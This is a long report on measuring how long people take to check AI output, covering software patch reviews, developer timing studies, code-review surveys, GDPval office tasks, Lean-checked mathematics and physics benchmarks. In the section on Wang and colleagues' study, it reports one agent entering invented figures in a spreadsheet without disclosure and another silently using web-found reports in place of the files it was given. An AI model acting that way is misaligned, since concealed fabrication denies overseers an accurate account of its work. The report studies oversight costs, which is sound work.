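In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Each issue has an automatic grader built from tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest. For the main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the patches that had passed the automatic grader and counted the others as rejected.

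METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. It did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from, although they may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from the style that an AI had written others. The maintainers worked in GitHub, the website where they normally review code, but without the automated checks that usually run alongside. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AIs to meet.

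The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, rejecting about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had already merged. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated most of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But a single reviewer's verdict is a noisy measurement, even when the reviewer is an expert. METR therefore counted 68% acceptance as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

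The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate on that adjusted scale, and about 35 points below it without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that the models passed the grader about 58% of the time on average and satisfied the maintainers about 23%.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the 68% figure could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Recalculating with 55% gives a gap of about 16 points, and using 81% gives about 30, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it does not disappear. Evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker, and it weakens further when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

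Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem. METR does not conclude that the models could do no better, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again. Better prompting might also close part of the gap.

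The stricter standard also shortens the time horizon. METR calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these issues of about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged success and about eight minutes when the maintainers did. Neither number is precise, because the benchmark records how long issues take to fix only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable. An overseer who assumes that a time horizon is the length of task an AI can finish to her own standard could overestimate that length by a factor of six.

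For every patch, the maintainers also recorded how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper version from scratch. Across a few hundred patches, these times would show how much the checking ratio between them varies and whether it changes with the size of the job. But METR's write-up and its appendix don't report the ratio or either set of times, and they don't link to data from which anyone else could calculate it.

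If METR releases the times, three features of the study will limit what readers can conclude from them. The from-scratch times are estimates by people who did not do the work. The human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, so the times are weak evidence about large changes. The maintainers also saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, and someone who has worked out the right fix once will probably read the next attempt faster. METR checked whether repetition made the maintainers harsher or more lenient and found no sign of it, but they could have read faster without changing their verdicts.

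This ratio would also use a maintainer's time to do the task, whereas METR's time horizons are mostly based on newcomers' times. In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, newcomers took at least five times as long as maintainers. Suppose a maintainer needs ten minutes to review a change that she could write in 30, a ratio of 0.33. If a contractor would need two and a half hours to write the same change, the ratio on the benchmark's scale is 0.07. Applying the maintainer's ratio to the contractor's time would give a checking time of 50 minutes instead of ten.

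### Timing developers as they work

METR had already tried Kwa's suggestion of screen recordings on a small scale. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether developers could use AI on each task, and they reported how long they worked on it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

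The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. This is a good reason to time the checking of AI output rather than trust a manager's impression that it is quick.

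To find out how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They discarded faulty recordings and any whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. On the 44 remaining tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

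The 9% combines checking with repair, so it isn't a checking ratio of 0.09. It also leaves out testing and debugging, which were labeled separately even though some of that work must have been checking the AI's code, and the time a colleague spent reviewing the finished pull request. The developers wrote much of the code themselves, so they had less AI output to check than someone who delegates a whole task.

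Developers spent some of their reading time on code they didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an AI's attempt before undoing all of it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Becker and colleagues caution that these developers were experts on large, mature projects, and that AI may help more on new projects or unfamiliar code.

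The tools have changed a great deal since then, and in August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true saving was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models do speed developers up, but it calls the trial method "now unreliable".

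Any attempt to time checking is harder when developers switch between tasks. Some developers start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. They told METR that this made it hard to report how long either task had taken. A person supervising four agents might read part of one output, answer a question from another agent, and return to the first output having forgotten half of it. The minutes she spends remembering where she was are also checking time, but start and stop times can't separate them from the rest. Screen recordings could show which task was on the screen at each moment, though someone would have to label them.

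### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grader

METR's studies needed a person to read every submission. The AI company Cognition has tried to record the maintainer's judgement once and then apply it automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the company's benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects. For each task, the maintainer lists which problems would stop them merging a change and which would only count against it. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks confirm that the AI's own tests fail on the original, broken code and that the AI has left unrelated files alone. A language model grades qualities such as readability against written instructions.

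One task is to write a new function that will send all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest the old way. The screen output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer had made splitting a warning this way a reason for rejection, because the two parts would go to different places if anyone later changed where the function sends warnings.

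Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, sets a higher standard than version 1.1. Its tasks have 43% more merge-blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. On version 1.1 they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

These scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A submission that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, but one that passes them all can still lose marks for style, so the share that passes all the blocking criteria is at least as high as the score. No maintainer reads the submissions when the benchmark runs, so Cognition reports no checking time.

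It does report how long the graders took to prepare. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which included writing the criteria and trying to cheat them. For the first version, they also had to write four solutions of differing quality to check whether the scores ranked them correctly. If reading one submission by hand took 30 minutes (an invented figure), a grader that took 40 hours to prepare would make up for that time after 80 submissions. A benchmark reaches that number quickly because it tests many models several times each.

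The extra care also exposed problems in code that the projects had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle cases the original had missed. One automated audit found a security hole. Together with the human patches that METR's maintainers rejected, this suggests that everyday review is fairly loose, so the time it takes is a poor guide to how long a thorough review would take. How thorough a review needs to be depends on the error rate and the stakes.

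### Review load in ordinary workplaces

Data on everyday code review at least covers current tools and many people. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 others at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Of the respondents, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since their colleagues started writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier.

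The figure of six to ten hours is the closest these studies come to measuring time spent checking, but it can't be converted into minutes per pull request because the survey did not count how many each person reviewed. It also covers human and AI work together. Respondents estimated the hours themselves, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

The survey is more informative about why AI code might take longer to check. Sixty per cent of respondents said they now met oversized pull requests more often, and 13% said less often. For authors who could not explain or justify a change, the figures were 49% and 26%. When the author can't answer, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for. Reviewers also used to adjust their effort to the author, skimming the work of a colleague who rarely made mistakes. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs the scrutiny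 he would give an intern's.

Surveys of reviewers elsewhere suggest the same. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The 239 respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Reading the author's description of the change ranked about third for human work and fourth for AI work, and writing feedback also ranked lower for AI work. Reviewers seem to rely less on what the author tells them when the author is an AI. But the rankings don't show whether total review time went up, since an activity can rank lower while taking just as long.

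Companies' own records don't rely on memory or opinion, but the times they contain usually don't show how long people spent checking and repairing code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses the number of comments and the time until merging as stand-ins for effort. Agents' pull requests had slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge, which could mean that people read them more cautiously. They could also have waited longer for review, because time to merge includes the hours when reviewers are busy and automated tests are running. Comment counts can mislead too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that comments from automated tools make human effort look larger than it is unless they are counted separately.

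He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, separated bot comments from human ones and found that review bots had written about half of all the comments in their data. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, when the data ends, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled.

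As the review load grew, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

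He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes than before, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change within two weeks. These results are mildly reassuring, but both measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and working code that will be hard to maintain, so they can't show that the skipped reviews were unnecessary.

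The same pattern appears in open-source projects. *On Autopilot? (2026)* reports that 79% of merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI together received no review or comment from anyone else. Many may have been simple changes that needed no review, but a table of review effort would list each one as AI work that took no effort to check.

Skipped reviews can therefore make checking look faster when it isn't. Suppose that a human review always takes 20 minutes, an invented figure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the fall from 89 to 68 reviews per hundred pull requests would then reduce the average review time per pull request from about 18 minutes to about 14. A manager who divided reviewers' hours by the number of pull requests would see checking time fall by nearly a quarter, even though each review still took 20 minutes.

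## Measuring the time it takes to check professional work, mathematics and physics

Most office work leaves no record of who reviewed it or for how long, but OpenAI has timed experts while they judged some of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task requires a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides.

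The time figures cover 220 of these tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one and 109 minutes to judge an AI's output, which gives a checking ratio of 0.27. The first figure comes from estimates by the professionals who wrote the tasks, which reviewers checked. The second comes from OpenAI's monitoring software, which timed each expert the first time they graded a given task, before familiarity with it could speed them up.

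That ratio is approximate. Another table in the paper gives the mean time to do the 220 tasks as 9.5 hours, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. Unlike an overseer, the graders ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices in detail, which probably takes longer than accepting or rejecting one. But an overseer usually has no other version to compare with the AI's work to see what it left out.

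### How a 90-fold gain becomes 1.12

OpenAI announced GDPval with the claim that the best models could do its tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts this with the arithmetic in OpenAI's own paper. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes per task, which is 90 times faster than an expert, but that counts only the time until the model delivers something. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the time for an expert who asks the model once, checks the result and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough:

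T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model works, R is the time it takes to check the output, and H is the time an expert takes to do the task. The win rate, w, is the share of outputs that graders preferred to a human expert's work. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so T = M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speed-up is H/T = 404/360, or about 1.12.

If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, she needs 1/w attempts on average and spends M + R on each. That comes to about 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but METR found that AIs tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, since a real expert would improve her instructions after each failure and get faster at checking.

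The paper gives these speeds for four OpenAI models, relative to an unaided expert:

| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four and the only one that makes the expert slower. Trying the AI first saves time only when w is greater than (M + R)/H, which for GPT-5 is 0.28. Because the model takes so little time, this break-even rate is close to the checking ratio. If checking took 80% as long as doing the work, more than about 80% of the AI's outputs would have to be usable to save time, at least where the expert redoes every rejected output from scratch.

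Under the formula, checking time also limits the speed-up. With a perfect model, w is 1 and nobody redoes anything, but the expert still takes 109 minutes to check the work, so the speed-up is 404/113.5, or about 3.6. If the model also worked instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.7. A larger speed-up would require faster checking or leaving some outputs unchecked. If a later model won 80% of comparisons and took as long as GPT-5, the speed-up would be about 2.1.

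The 1.12 speed-up assumes that the expert redoes every rejected output, which is harsh. Lijo calculates that if rejected work took no time to fix, one try with GPT-5 would reach the 3.6 ceiling, so the true speed-up lies between 1.12 and 3.6. A second round of grading suggests it is well above 1.12. Other experts looked at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, and their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only those outputs, she would redo at most 18% of all outputs, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, and nobody timed the repairs.

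The formula leaves out the time companies spend reviewing their employees' work, which makes the AI look worse. It also assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes, which makes the AI look better. Two human graders agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time, so reviewers would miss some bad outputs. About 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs were classed as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and one such output could outweigh many hours of saved work.

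### Faster work with more wrong answers

An experiment with management consultants shows how a time saving can hide errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo restates, deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, was the fastest at 26.2 minutes and the least accurate at 60%. Together, the two AI groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI.

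On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI were about 25% faster and produced better work. A manager who looked only at completion time would see a similar saving on tasks that didn't suit the model.

Over a hundred tasks, the third group saved 1,150 minutes and produced about 24 more wrong answers than the consultants without AI. Lijo calculates that the saving disappears if each extra wrong answer adds more than about 47 minutes of work. If a supervisor has somebody redo each of these answers by hand in 37.7 minutes, and the new answer is always right, she has about 226 minutes left for finding the errors, or a little over two minutes of extra checking for each of the hundred answers. The consultants' times cover the whole task, including any checking they did themselves, so they can't be used to calculate a checking ratio.

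*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 attempts by hired freelancers with 64 by AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88.6% less time than the freelancers, and 88.3% less on tasks that both completed successfully. Wang and colleagues note that a person might still have to verify the agents' work, but the measured times end when the agents deliver it and don't include any checking afterward.

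The freelancers' times include some checking. The more proficient freelancers often paused to inspect their work, sometimes just by opening a file and sometimes by going over the calculations.

The agents' mistakes would also have taken some effort to catch. One agent couldn't extract the figures from scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and searched the web for reports instead. A reviewer who looked only at the finished document could miss both problems. To catch the invented figures, she would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills, which would mean redoing much of the original task.

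Some of the freelancers used AI. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from only about three attempts. About a quarter of the 48 attempts involved AI, and freelancers handed over the whole task in a quarter of those. Wang and colleagues add that these freelancers may have been less skilled to begin with.

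### What a Lean proof check settles

A mathematical proof can take an expert a long time to check, because one bad step can invalidate it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions for AI. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do this part of the checking. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. The proof is a certificate in the sense used for NP problems, and the kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows as written, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, so nobody has to read the steps. Lean can also list any extra assumptions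 the proof relies on.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, somebody still has to read the theorem to make sure it states what was intended. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that ordinary mathematics can be mistranslated into Lean, in which case the kernel certifies the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most two, but her Lean statement doesn't require the two primes to be different. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, so the statement follows at once from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean will correctly accept the proof, but the hard problem remains unsolved.

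This worry comes up in practice. In January 2026, Lean users discussed a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). Skrivan asked whether experts had double-checked the proof's formal version of the problem, and said he thought that version was wrong.

Even so, reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a 199-page AI-written paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for a misleading statement. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that a reader has to check the formal statements instead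 of 249 pages. Statements that rely on newly written definitions take longer to check, because the reader has to check the definitions too.

Producing the formal proof also takes time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra needed a further 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. This was machine time, so it counts towards the resources used for verification but not towards the checking time.

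### Checking 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or partial progress on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech and colleagues report that the model averaged about three hours of computing per result. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) had their main results formalised in Lean.

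The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also made repairs to 14 papers, repairs that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

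Papers that depend on each other take longer to check than their page counts suggest. The release included a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who wants to trust it has to check three papers. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for checking that is still undone when people start to build on a result. They argue that the length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, since a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. An expert might need only minutes to settle a question that would take a novice days. Their commentary includes no timings, but the sign error fits their argument well.

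The accounts of mathematicians trying to read the papers are anecdotes and forecasts. According to Signal Desk's headline, mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release, but that estimate covers the whole profession and can't be converted into hours per paper. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Rejecting a paper for that reason takes little time but doesn't establish whether the proof is correct.

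Suppose, using invented times for illustration, that a specialist needs 20 hours to check an ordinary manuscript and one hour to compare a formal statement with the original problem. Checking the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof would then take 8,380 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person, assuming that person knew enough mathematics to read them all. Checking the 300 with a formal proof would take 300 hours. The 8,380-hour estimate would be far too low if many of the manuscripts without formal proofs were as hard to read as the one Lee's colleague gave up on.

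Even with measured checking times, nobody could calculate a checking ratio for these papers, because the ratio also requires the time a human takes to do the work, and no human had solved the problems. Mathematicians had spent years on some of them without success, so those years don't show how long a solution would take.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Physics calculations often end in a number, which makes them quick to grade if someone already knows the answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. When an answer was a formula, the researchers generally supplied values for its variables, so that a program could compare numbers instead of deciding whether two formulas were equivalent. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.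 GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under three dollars per problem.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked it wrong on several other problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. The grading key also had to allow more than one answer to two problems whose wording did not specify a convention.

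Comparing two numbers takes seconds, but working out which is wrong can require an expert to go back through the calculation. Chandra and colleagues give no times for that work. An overseer in a real research group would usually have no reference answer. To get one, she might have to do the calculation herself, which would bring her checking ratio to about 1.

As AI systems improve, a larger share of the disagreements between their answers and the reference answers will come from errors in the references. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of reference answers are wrong and that the AI's errors are independent of them. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, about one disagreement in 12 occurs because only the reference is wrong. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, about three in four do. In that second case, most of the answers marked wrong by a grader that always trusts the reference would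 be correct.

Rechecking only the disagreements would also miss any mistake that the specialist and the AI both made. Such shared mistakes are a real possibility because some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

### The measured cases side by side

The table sets these cases beside METR's early study of AI-written software. Empty cells mark times that these studies do not supply.

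| Work | Doing time | Checking time | Checking ratio | What the times cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval office tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 min | 109 min | 0.27 | Experts' estimates of doing time; recorded grading time |
| Consulting task unsuited to GPT-4 (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | 37.7 min | | | Whole task, including consultants' own checks |
| 16 computer-based tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Recorded; agents took 88.6% less | | | Agents' times stop at delivery |
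| Open-source software issues (METR, 2025) | 78 min | | | Repair estimated at 42 min; reading not timed |
| OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics | | | | No human had solved the problems |
| Theoretical physics calculations (Chandra and colleagues) | About a day or less | | | Researchers' estimate; graded against known answers |

Only the GDPval row has a checking ratio, and overseers should be careful about applying it to their own work. The 220 tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours to do, and the ratio of 0.27 is the average checking time divided by the average doing time. The averages would be the same whether each task took about a quarter as long to check as to do or every task took 109 minutes to check. In the second case, the ratio would be about 3.6 for the shortest task and less than 0.02 for the longest.

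## Testing whether task length predicts checking time

GDPval's averages don't show whether long tasks take longer to check than short ones. Overseers need to know this because people are giving AI longer and longer tasks. If checking a task always takes a quarter as long as doing it, moving from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks raises the checking time per task from 15 minutes to ten hours. If checking time doesn't depend on task length, it stays at 15 minutes.

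Arguments about task length often conflate two claims: that the time a person needs for a task predicts whether an AI will succeed at it, and that this time predicts how long the result takes to check. Either can be true without the other. Suppose an AI's success at sudoku falls steadily as the puzzles take people longer to solve. Length predicts success very well, but every completed grid needs the same 27 short checks, one for each row, column and box. Suppose instead that an AI translates every eight-hour manual correctly and botches every eight-hour tax return. Length doesn't predict success here, but a reviewer might need two hours to check either one. Evidence that length predicts success poorly therefore doesn't show, by itself, that it predicts checking time poorly.

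Benchmarks record whether AI succeeds at a task, so we have far more evidence about success than about checking time. That evidence is still useful to an overseer, because one of the better explanations for why AI does well on some long tasks and badly on others involves checking.

### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

Doing time would be *sufficient* for predicting success if nothing else about a task improved the prediction. In symbols,

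d = f(t) + ε

where d is how hard the task is for an AI, t is its doing time, f is some fixed function, and ε is a small error unrelated to the task's other features. Two tasks of equal length would then be about equally hard, and it wouldn't matter which two-hour tasks a benchmark happened to include.

The function f doesn't have to be a straight line. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is compatible with sufficiency if the tasks in it are about equally hard. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours are harder to reconcile with sufficiency, because it always completes some of these tasks and never completes others. The longest are only twice as long as the shortest, which on a typical METR curve changes the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, so something other than length must separate the tasks GPT-5 always completes from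 the ones it never does.

How clearly a task is defined may also affect whether an AI succeeds, since METR's original study found that AIs did worse on messier work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI succeeds at 70% of clearly defined two-hour tasks and 30% of vague ones. It will succeed at 66% of tasks on a benchmark where nine in ten are clear, but only 46% in an office where four in ten are clear, even though all the tasks are the same length.

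The mix of tasks at each length affects METR's published numbers. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench.

Differences between fields are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The leading models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating websites and desktop programs. Those models are long out of date, but the ratio shows that a horizon in minutes can mean little unless the field is specified. For example, an AI with a 100-minute horizon in software, a two-minute horizon in computer use and METR's average slope of 0.6 in both would complete 88% of ten-minute software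 tasks and 20% of ten-minute computer-use tasks.

Some of that gap may come from the AI's tools. In one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that human completion times don't measure. Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, but were around two years behind. Task length may therefore be a reasonable guide within a field even where it fails across fields.

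Task length doesn't predict failure well in every field, however. METR judged length too weak a predictor to support a time horizon if, for more than half the models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos failed that test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of them correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so the trend predicts that it would fail half the time only when videos last more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. Video length also doesn't measure how long the task takes a person, because a person can skip to the relevant minute.

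SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, shows a similar problem. Each job is listed with the price a client paid, and more expensive jobs ought to be harder. But the success of OpenAI's o1 model did not correlate significantly with price, which surprised METR because the work seemed close to that in other software benchmarks. This is evidence against price as a measure of difficulty, not against length, but it shows that a sensible stand-in can fail when tested. A manager who budgets for checking based on how long a job used to take is relying on a stand-in that might fail in the same way.

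More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. They completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The gap between 79% and 25% would count against sufficiency only if the two kinds of work took people about equally long, and watching a training run may well take less time.

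### Software that an AI can test for itself

Within software, AIs appear able to manage much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on *easy-and-cheap-to-verify* software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. A task is easy and cheap to verify if the AI itself can test its progress quickly and at little cost.

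In his explanation, the AI first builds a set of tests, then changes its work, runs the tests, fixes whatever failed and repeats this for as long as its budget allows. If the task is to write a replacement for an existing program, the AI can run both programs on thousands of inputs and treat every difference as a fault to repair. It may make poor decisions, but few ruin the work because the tests keep exposing the results. Several AIs can write tests separately, so one AI's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole set.

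A simple model shows how this could lengthen a time horizon so much. Suppose an AI makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If its tests catch 95% of those mistakes and it repairs each one they catch, the rate of fatal mistakes falls to 0.05%, and it can complete a task 20 times as long, about 1,390 steps, half the time. The 95% is invented and happens to reproduce Greenblatt's estimate, and real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

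The factor of 20 is the judgement of one researcher, Greenblatt, who had previously expected a factor of about four and considers well over 100 plausible. He based it partly on a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and partly on his own trials. He keeps most of the tasks in those trials secret. In two of them, he gave AIs software projects that he thought would take three to 30 person-years, and he estimated that the AIs completed three to 12 months of useful work on each. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 20 gives six working weeks, and multiplying it by 100 gives about seven months. Both fit his wider guess that the public models of March 2026 had a horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

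Greenblatt also distinguishes tasks that the AI can test for itself from tasks that only its developer can check easily, such as a program whose test suite the AI can't see. A developer can train an AI on both kinds, but the AI can correct itself as it works only on tasks it can test. He thinks an AI benefits much more from being able to test its own work than from its developer being able to check it easily.

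His account implies that tasks of equal length vary widely in how easily an AI can test them. The time an overseer needs to check the work might not vary in the same way. The software from Greenblatt's trials had bugs, missing features and low-quality code, even though the AIs tested it throughout. Someone who only needs the program to match the old one on a given set of inputs can accept it within minutes, but someone who has to maintain it for five years has months' worth of code to read.

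### Work that depends on judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks on which an AI can't quickly test its progress. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments.

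According to the same report, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models produced no useful designs. Either a design can meet the bar without being useful, or the finding leaves out some progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

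These results support Greenblatt's view that AI does better where it can test its own work, but they don't show that judgement tasks take long to check. An experienced researcher might reject a bad evaluation design in two minutes, but a good one could take her a week to check, because she would have to build it and try it on several models before she knew whether it measured anything.

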